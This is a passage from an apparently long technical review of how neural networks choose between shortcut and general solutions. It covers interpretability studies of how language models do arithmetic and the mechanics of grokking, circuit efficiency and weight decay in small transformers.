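The experiments on feature strength compared features that take the same amount of computation, and networks still strongly preferred one of them. A shortcut therefore doesn't have to need less computation than the alternative for a network to prefer it. To find out whether needing less computation also helps, researchers would have to compare two features that networks learn equally quickly but that need different numbers of layers.

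Researchers could train one network on a shallow feature and another on a deeply buried one, strengthening the buried feature until both networks needed the same number of training steps. They could then train new networks on data containing both features. These networks should still favour the shallow feature if the amount of computation matters, but neither feature should have a consistent advantage if only learning speed matters. Hermann and colleagues' experiment with buried features matched the strength of the two features, but this doesn't ensure that networks learn them equally quickly.

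Another test would remove the advantage the shallow feature gets from being learned first. Researchers would train a network on the deep feature alone, then add an equally predictive shallow one and continue training for a long time. If the network kept using the deep feature, this would suggest that networks usually rely on shortcuts because they learn them first. If it gradually switched, something other than learning order would favour the shallow feature, possibly that it takes less computation. Weight decay could also cause a switch if the shallow solution needed smaller weights, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment without it.

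Parity allows the opposite comparison, because its solution is quick to run but slow to learn. Researchers could pair a parity feature with one that takes more layers to compute but fewer training steps to learn. Networks would tend to use parity if they prefer features that need little computation, and the deeper feature if they prefer whatever gradient descent learns fastest. Measuring prediction depth would help to check that networks use more layers for the deeper feature.

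## Do language models do arithmetic with heuristics or algorithms?

A network can take shortcuts in its method as well as in the features it relies on. The addition algorithm taught in school works one column at a time, with each column needing the carry from the one before, and it works for numbers of any length. A heuristic gives the right answer on some range of inputs without carrying out the general procedure, as when someone sees at a glance that 36 + 59 is a little under 100. A language model could add small numbers correctly with either, so researchers have to look inside it to find out which it uses.

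### The neurons behind a subtraction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 300. Each number was a single token, and the model had to answer in one forward pass.

To find the circuit (the components that matter), Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much probability moved from the original problem's answer to the unrelated one's. For subtraction, six of the model's 1,024 attention heads (units of its attention layers) were enough. The most general of these heads each copied information from one token to the position of the "=" sign. The MLP layers, which process each position separately, did most of the remaining computation there.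 When they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average output, the right answer kept about 96% of its score, averaged over the four operations.

Each neuron in an MLP layer combines its inputs into a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to that number. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 layers involved, or 3,200 in total, were enough for accurate answers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it.

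Many of the neurons follow a recognisable rule. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction problems with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as results divisible by 8, or to a digit pattern, such as a 5 in the tens place. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later neurons. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

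### How the rules add up

Three rules are enough to single out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. The first belongs to the neuron in layer 24, and the other two are invented examples of digit patterns:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No rule identifies the answer by itself, but only 158 satisfies all three. A model gives each candidate a probability proportional to e^score. If each rule adds one point, 158 has the highest score of the numbers from 0 to 999 but a probability of only about 1%, because 20 other numbers have two points and many more have one. If each rule adds five points, its probability is 87%. A model with weak rules therefore needs many of them to give the right answer a high probability.

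Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching neurons off. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. We'd expect a partial loss if several rules support each answer. They also removed neurons chosen separately for each problem, based on the rules that applied to it. In the Pythia model, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less.

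Llama 3 8B had relevant rules even for the problems it got wrong. These problems had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons together added less to the right answer's score.

People chose the categories by looking for patterns they could recognise, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge could bias the result. They also note that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently. Sorting neurons by the results they respond to doesn't explain how a neuron detects that a result lies between 150 and 180 or ends in 8.

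### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer part of an answer. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a roughly as a fixed linear combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial that completes a turn every T steps. A steady movement combined with a rotation traces a helix.

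On such dials, adding numbers means adding angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. This gives the last digit without a carry. On the dial with period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The period-10 dial is still useful because its numbers are 36 degrees apart, while those on the period-100 dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because dials are more accurate than a single steadily growing quantity.

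They tested the helix by patching, which means copying internal state from one problem into another. GPT-J's internal state at each token is a list of 4,096 values. Copying the full state for one of the two numbers in a problem raised the score of that problem's answer in the other problem by 8.3 points. Copying only the part the helix describes, which takes nine values, raised it by 7.2.

In GPT-J, attention heads in roughly layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together at the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after a similar method in small networks trained on modular addition (discussed later). But they couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so it is a hypothesis that the model does this by rotation. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama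 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the same sum. The Anthropic researchers replaced the model's neurons with 30 million easier-to-interpret artificial units, called features, and followed how the features influence one another on a given prompt.

For 36 + 59, they found two main paths running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating one for "ends in 5". Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is close enough to select 95 over 85 and 105. No step carries a 1 into the tens column, because the estimate is of the whole sum. When they asked the model how it got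 the answer, its response described the school method, including the carry.

The last-digit feature also activates outside explicit sums, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation. In one example, volume 36 of a journal whose numbering starts from 1959 should be dated 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. They caution that their method gives satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even these explanations are simplified.

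### Do the accounts conflict?

The three accounts mostly describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels. The helix describes how a model represents numbers, the heuristics describe when individual neurons are active, and the two paths describe how groups of features work together. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 can use the helix's period-10 component, and one that responds to a range can combine the linear component with the period-100 component. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of such waves, the formulas preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

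One remaining disagreement is whether the model builds a shared representation of the sum before producing the answer. In the Clock account, it does, and later layers read the answer from that representation. In the bag-of-heuristics account, many neurons separately raise the scores of plausible answers, and the model need not represent the exact sum before the end. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of a more complex mechanism. The mechanism may differ between models, since the evidence for a shared sum is strongest in GPT-J and weaker in the Llama family, where Nikankin and colleagues did most of their work.

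Whether any of this counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. Nikankin and colleagues define heuristics by what neurons respond to. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) instead tests whether the correct rule for the task or one of several cruder rules best predicts the model's behaviour. By that standard, "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is a correct step of the school method, whereas "near 36 plus near 60 is near 92" is an approximation.

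A general procedure should also work on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right for numbers up to 99, but Nikankin and colleagues measured 23% for numbers up to 300. Some of the difference comes from the prompts, since Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions that improved the results. Even so, whatever GPT-J has learned works poorly on larger numbers.

### Fragments of multiplication

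Multiplication takes more steps, so a model without a general method should fail sooner. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT 55%. They then finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included step-by-step working.

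To find out whether the model had learned a procedure or was reusing pieces of work it had seen, Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a graph of steps. To multiply 49 by 7, for example, you calculate 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then calculate 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. For each step, they checked how often that step and all the steps leading up to it had appeared together in training. These fragments were significantly more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that transformers reduce multi-step problems to matching familiar fragments.

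The evidence for this is only a correlation, and the most common fragments may also be the easiest. The results for multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, are more striking. For 82.3% of the correct answers, the model's written working contained at least one mistake. The model must have reached many of these answers another way, perhaps by remembering the product from its earlier training.

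The models also learned patterns at the two ends of the answer. The first digit of a product depends heavily on the first digits of the numbers being multiplied, and its last digit depends only on their last digits. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern in transformers trained on multiplication by a single digit. They learned the units digit quickly and the remaining digits in order from the most significant. Transformers trained on addition learned the most significant digit first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order in which carries travel.

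Errors in recent small models also suggest separate signals for size and remainder. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five such models on nearly 17,000 multiplications without tools or written reasoning. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This would make sense if the model tracks a period of 2 more reliably than a period of 10. But the effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models tested.

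Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers might be inherently limited on problems with many steps. AI systems have since produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, as Bolton and colleagues note, so this no longer holds for models that can reason in writing or use tools. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), reasoning models multiplied numbers in base 7 and wrote an average of 7,391 tokens per problem. In one setting, a 14-billion-weight model solved only 14% of these problems on its first attempt but 84% within 32 attempts. Matching familiar products can't easily explain success in such an unfamiliar number system. However, written reasoning gives a model far more serial steps than a single forward pass, so we can't infer from these results what happens within one pass.

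### Do algorithms take over with scale or training?

The evidence so far doesn't show larger models or longer training replacing heuristics with something more general, as we would expect if heuristics were just an early stage. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia from 23,000 training steps, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end of training at 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually and explained most of the performance throughout, with no sign of a different mechanism earlier or later. Results for Llama 3 70B were similar to those for the 8B version. Removing heuristic neurons from Llama 3 70B had an even clearer effect than in Pythia or GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues take as a sign of a more sophisticated bag of heuristics. No comparable analysis covers the largest models of 2026.

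Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 steps, about 60 passes through the data, to see whether it would grok the task, that is, suddenly start to solve unseen kinds of problem long after it had fitted its examples. It didn't improve on larger problems. They suggest that the task may be too hard for grokking, but they couldn't rule out success after even longer training.

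The clearest sign to look for that a model uses the school method is how it handles carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained classifiers to read from a model's layers whether a three-digit sum involved a carry. The classifiers' accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% for every column by layer 19. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and evidence that some other mechanism handles carries.

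Researchers may be able to read a carry from a model's internal states even if the model doesn't use it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether Olmo 3 7B uses carries by swapping internal states between problems that differed in one carry. If the model used the carry as the school method does, one digit of the answer should have changed in a predictable way. Swapping the states directly produced the predicted answer in none of the 64 pairs. A method that learns which part of the state to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases before reinforcement learning and 12.5% after it. Dalton notes that the swaps may have targeted the wrong places, so the model could still be using carries in a form the tests missed.

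Changing how a model learns has a clearer effect. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared standard training with implicit chain of thought, which teaches a model to write out its working and then gradually removes the written steps. The model trained with implicit chain of thought learned to multiply. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* explains that this model's early layers compute products of pairs of digits and store them at particular positions, and later layers retrieve the products needed for each digit of the answer. Researchers could read running sums from this model's internal states but not from the standard model's.

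So the network could represent a structured solution that ordinary gradient descent didn't find, much as in the logic problems of Vompa and Tammet. Standard training never solved the task, so this isn't a preference between two equally good solutions. The format of the problems also matters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on four-digit multiplication in a suitable format explicitly represents the carry in the spaces. The paper argues that this is compatible with large language models using heuristics, because their training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

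### Few steps, many neurons

A bag of heuristics needs few serial steps because its rules can run in parallel. If 20 neurons each raise the score of 158, none of them needs another's output, even if they are in different layers. This fits the finding that late layers in language models mostly add to the prediction independently. However, nobody has counted the serial steps in these circuits, and some neurons depend on earlier ones.

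The drawback of these circuits is their width. A textbook circuit for adding two ten-bit binary numbers (up to 1,023) needs about 50 logic gates, though a carry may have to pass through all ten positions in turn. Llama 3 8B has 3,200 important neurons for addition alone. The comparison is rough, because the neurons also have to convert tokens into quantities and quantities into scores for a thousand possible answers. But these circuits don't look like the product of strong pressure to use as little computation as possible.

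The way an ordinary neuron works shows how width can replace depth. Suppose it adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active if the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 36 + 59 and for 35 + 60, it must also be active for 36 + 60 or 35 + 59, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. It therefore can't detect a sum of exactly 95. A network can add another layer to combine imprecise signals into a precise one. Or it can use more neurons in the same layer, for instance some that respond to sums of at least 95 and others that respond to sums of at least 96 and cancel them out. (The neurons in Llama models multiply two such totals, so they escape this restriction.)

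Newer models also benefit from extra width when they have to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler text, which adds width but no depth, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on a set of competition maths problems from 45% to 51%.

This evidence fits a limit on serial depth better than a preference for less computation. But a hard limit can't be the whole reason models use heuristics for small numbers. Adding three-digit numbers by the school method takes only three column steps, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, although it would first have to split each token into digits. Gradient descent may find heuristics more easily than algorithms. A rule that narrows the answer to between 150 and 180 improves predictions as soon as the model learns it, while a carry doesn't help until the model can both compute it and use it.

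## What changes inside a network when it groks?

Gradient descent sometimes finds a crude solution first, then replaces it with a general method long after the network has fitted its training examples. Researchers call this delayed change grokking. They understand it best in networks small enough that they can work out the whole method from the weights.

### Filling in a table

Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of such calculations. Each network saw a random part of a table and had to work out the missing entries. Every number was a separate token, so the network couldn't see digits and had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

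In the most dramatic run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the others until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master them. Developers would normally have stopped training long before that. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the OpenAI team discovered the effect by accidentally training a small network for far too long.

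Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to solve unseen entries by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. On some tables, the networks never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when those made up 95% of the table.

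Weight decay helped more than any other change to training that Power and colleagues tried. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with some later explanations.

### Addition with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch (a pass through the data) was one training step. The network learned to add numbers by adding angles, much like the Clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models.

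It works in four steps:

1. The network's first weights convert each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network uses several values of k.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply these values together and combine the products, which gives the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
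   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   This has its highest possible value, 1, when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

A modulus of 5 and a single frequency are enough to check this by hand. With k = 1, each number is a multiple of 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network starts with

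cos 216° = −0.809, sin 216° = −0.588
cos 288° = 0.309, sin 288° = −0.951

The formulas in step 2 give

cosine of the sum = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
sine of the sum = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

Step 3 then scores the five candidates:

| Candidate c | cos(72°c) | sin(72°c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.588 | 1.000 |
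| 3 | −0.809 | −0.588 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.309 | −0.951 | −0.809 |

The winning answer is 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 is 2 modulo 5. The network gets this answer without subtracting 5, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

With a modulus of 113, one frequency isn't enough in practice. At any single frequency, some wrong answers are only 3.2 degrees from the right one, so they score 0.998 against its 1. At k = 14, these are the answers off by 8. But at k = 35 an answer off by 8 scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, against 2 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four others, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

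The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed these ten patterns, the network did worse than random guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

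According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers found that changing the training settings could lead a network to solve the same task with a different circuit, which they called the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock.

### Progress that test accuracy misses

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they measured how much the network relied on them at earlier points in training. They used two main measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only those frequencies are kept in its scores, and it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the network can fit the examples by memorising them.

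These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still gets the training pairs right and the unseen pairs wrong. But the excluded loss rises, because the network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depend on the general circuit. Test accuracy jumps only in the third phase, when the network has already built the circuit and is removing what remains of the memorised solution.

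The delay makes sense if both solutions contribute to the same scores. Both favour the right answer on training pairs, but the memorised part adds errors on unseen pairs. Suppose that on an unseen pair the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and the memorised part moves each score by up to 10 points in either direction. The network will often be wrong. If the lead grows to 8 points and the errors shrink to at most 3, it will always be right. A gradual change in both quantities can therefore produce a fairly sudden change in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because accuracy on unseen pairs improved earlier when they kept only the key frequencies.

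All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. The measures can't predict when the jump will come, partly because researchers can calculate them only after understanding the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking. Nobody has an equally complete account of how a large language model learns a skill.

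The memorised and general solutions may also be less distinct than the names of the phases suggest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that many frequencies grow inside each neuron from the start, at different rates. This produces a distorted version of the Fourier solution that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. One frequency then dominates each neuron, and weight decay prunes the others. On this account, the network partly learns the general method while memorising and later removes the distortions, rather than discarding a lookup table.

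### What has to happen for cleanup

The total size of the weights fell during circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives both phases. When they trained without it, the network didn't grok and the excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could take the place of weight decay.

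*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) measures how much weight decay networks need to grok, mostly using four-layer transformers and addition modulo 97. Below a weight decay strength of about 0.016, hardly any networks grokked in the time allowed. By 0.1, nearly all did, and between 0.1 and 2 the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At 10, training collapsed.

Networks can sometimes grok without weight decay, though, as in Power and colleagues' million-step run. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without it while their weights kept growing, and presents this as evidence against the cleanup account. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the sudden instabilities common in training without weight decay may act as a hidden penalty on the memorised solution, but this is speculation. It is safer to conclude that cleanup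 under weight decay explains the jump in Nanda and colleagues' networks, and that other networks may grok in another way.

Experiments with different learning rules support the idea that leftover weights can block generalisation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with several alternatives on modular addition. Some alternatives fitted the training set but still got almost every unseen sum wrong after 15,000 epochs. These networks kept more weight in directions that didn't affect their answers on the training examples. The amount of this weight separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't, with no overlap, across nine set-ups with three runs each. Weight decay normally shrinks such weights, but a learning rule that doesn't follow the gradient can keep restoring them.

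Cleanup also requires that the memorised part is no longer necessary. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113 after replacing some of the training answers with wrong ones. To fit the wrong answers, the networks had to keep some memorised machinery however good their general method became. Large networks learned both the general method and the wrong answers. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, Liu and Lu could recover near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Most of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers was in the frequencies they removed.

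After 200,000 epochs of training, normally with weight decay, those networks still contained the memorised part, and it still worsened their answers to unseen sums. Removing whole neurons improved those answers much less than removing frequencies did, so the two solutions largely shared the same neurons. A penalty on weights will not remove a mechanism that the network still needs for its training examples, even if that mechanism worsens its answers to other examples.

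Cleanup therefore shows that training can remove a mechanism that is no longer useful, if something penalises it. It provides little evidence about how quickly or reliably this would happen in a large model. The network in the main experiment had fewer than 250,000 weights and was trained on the same 3,800 or so examples thousands of times. Building the circuit took about 8,000 epochs, and cleanup took another 4,600. When Nanda and colleagues trained a similar network on sums of five-digit numbers and generated new examples for every step, it improved on training and test problems at the same rate. It had no fixed set of examples to memorise, so there was no memorised solution to clean up. The same task produced grokking when they used only 700 examples.

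The clean solution may not last either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose test accuracy fell substantially long after they had grokked. Verma similarly found that four of 20 networks trained for 20,000 epochs with weight decay failed to keep the accuracy they had gained.

### Neither solution saves a layer

Nanda and colleagues' main network has only one layer. Its memorised solution and its Fourier circuit both pass through the same attention heads and the same set of neurons, so neither gives an answer in fewer layers than the other. Even if grokking replaces a clumsy solution with an efficient one, this experiment can't show whether training favours fast solutions, in the sense of solutions that use fewer layers.

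Grokking doesn't clearly show a preference for less total computation either. Cleanup left the network with far fewer frequencies, but at least 433 of its 512 neurons still followed them. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay and dropout help because they encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons. When they tried a penalty that pushes a network to rely on few neurons instead, none of the networks grokked, though they tested only three strengths and the penalty may have been too strong. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, training had evidently kept many neurons that the task hardly needed, since a pruning procedure could remove an average of 191 neurons from one type of grokked network and 160 from another while test accuracy stayed at about 90%.

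Experiments with more layers could in principle show whether training favours shallow solutions. Nanda and colleagues trained five two-layer transformers, and all of them learned a version of the Fourier method. The answer came almost entirely through the second layer's neurons. When the researchers replaced the signal that bypasses these neurons with its average value, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. A strong bias towards finishing early might have left the second layer idle. But they didn't test whether the first layer was essential, so the networks may have used both layers or only the second.

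*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) compared networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers on addition modulo 97. Four of the five two-layer networks grokked, none of the four-layer ones did, and three of the five eight-layer ones did. The eight-layer networks were also wider and had skip connections. All five four-layer networks grokked when they were made wider and trained with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay, so depth alone hadn't caused the failure. Manir and Rupa measured whether and when each network grokked, but not how many of its layers the solution used.

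Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing depth in *Grokking*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and used activation patching to find out which attention heads affected its answers. After 1,000 steps, when the network had memorised the training data, influential heads were scattered through all 48 layers. After 100,000 steps, when it had grokked, they were concentrated near the beginning and the end. Skipping the attention heads in a middle layer then made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deep network had become a shallow one.

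This is the best evidence from grokking that a general solution can use fewer layers than a memorised one, and it is consistent with the image experiments, in which random labels took more layers to fit. But Zhang and colleagues skipped only attention heads, and the middle MLP layers could still continue the calculation once attention has brought the two numbers together. The paper is also inconsistent about how much of the network is idle. The main text gives layers 16 to 31, which would leave 32 layers in use for a task that one layer can do, while an appendix gives roughly layers 4 to 44. The main grokking runs also used strong weight decay so, as in the image experiments, a preference for small weights could explain why the middle layers became idle.

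## Why does the memorised solution lose?

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a network, including those of the general solution, so it can explain grokking only if it weakens the memorised solution more. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this happens because the general solution produces larger outputs from the same amount of weight.

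### Output per unit of weight

With weight decay, training in effect minimises

prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the first term by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Higher scores usually take larger weights, which increase the second term. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as how large its scores are for a given parameter norm. Suppose the general circuit needs a norm of 1 to produce a certain score and the memorised one needs a norm of 2. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so the memorised circuit costs four times as much. Gradient descent can then lower the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorised one, even though the network's answers to the training examples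 stay the same.

The delay also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorised one. Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and let gradient descent adjust how strongly each contributed. The test error fell late, as in grokking. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient than the memorised one, and it fell without a delay when both tables were equally quick to learn. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them. Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop more slowly.

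The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorised solution has to store each new example, while a general solution handles it without any change. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, and at some critical size the two solutions are equally efficient. Below that size, memorising is more efficient.

To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some one-layer transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on so much data that over 95% of the output came from the Fourier method. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the Fourier networks. Efficiency also varied a lot between random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some Fourier networks.

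Random labels may overstate how hard it is to memorise real sums. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that before transformers grokked modular addition, their accuracy on unseen pairs matched the share of those pairs whose reverse was in the training set. The networks had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a, so they could store two sums as one.

### Making a network ungrok

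If efficiency determines which solution survives, a network that has grokked should return to memorising when its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every sum modulo 113, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The change from high to low accuracy was sharp and occurred at almost the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The efficiency account also predicts this, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Networks also ungrokked on many of nine other tasks.

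This is strong evidence that training can favour one solution over another for reasons other than learning order. The networks already had the general method, which still answered every remaining training example correctly, yet training replaced it with a lookup table. This result isn't evidence about depth, because these networks again had only one layer.

Close to the critical dataset size, the account allows a network to end up with a mixture of the two circuits, and with middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for this partial grokking in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, and at least 6 clearly ended that way. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

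These runs also suggest that there is no single critical dataset size. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started from the general solution kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

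### What sets the length of the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the training settings affect the time to grok. The study covers 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Among the 297 runs that grokked, the number of steps before the network generalised was roughly proportional to

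D^(−2.04) · λ^(−0.64) · η^(−0.50) · H^(−0.27)

where D is the share of the table used for training, λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate and H is the width. Doubling the data made networks generalise about four times as fast. Doubling weight decay made them 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the width only 1.2 times.

The large effect of data fits the efficiency account, since every new example makes memorising less efficient. But more data also gives the general circuit a stronger training signal, which could have the same effect. Kataria tracked the parameter norm in 20 runs. In all 14 that had a real delay, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it finished memorising, typically by more than half. But every run used weight decay, so we'd expect the norm to fall in any case.

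Kataria also conjectures that below a weight decay strength of about 1.0, the memorised solution is stable and generalisation is suppressed. The results don't support a hard limit. Only 59 of the completed runs failed to grok within 150,000 steps. Even if all 59 had a weight decay below 1.0, at least 105 other runs with weight decay below 1.0 did grok. Verma also found a far lower threshold.

These studies leave open whether a smaller norm causes grokking or only accompanies it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by intervening. When they let small networks train freely on modular addition with weight decay, the networks grokked at almost the same norm across a wide range of training set sizes. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks grokked at whatever level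 they were held, but the time it took was proportional to

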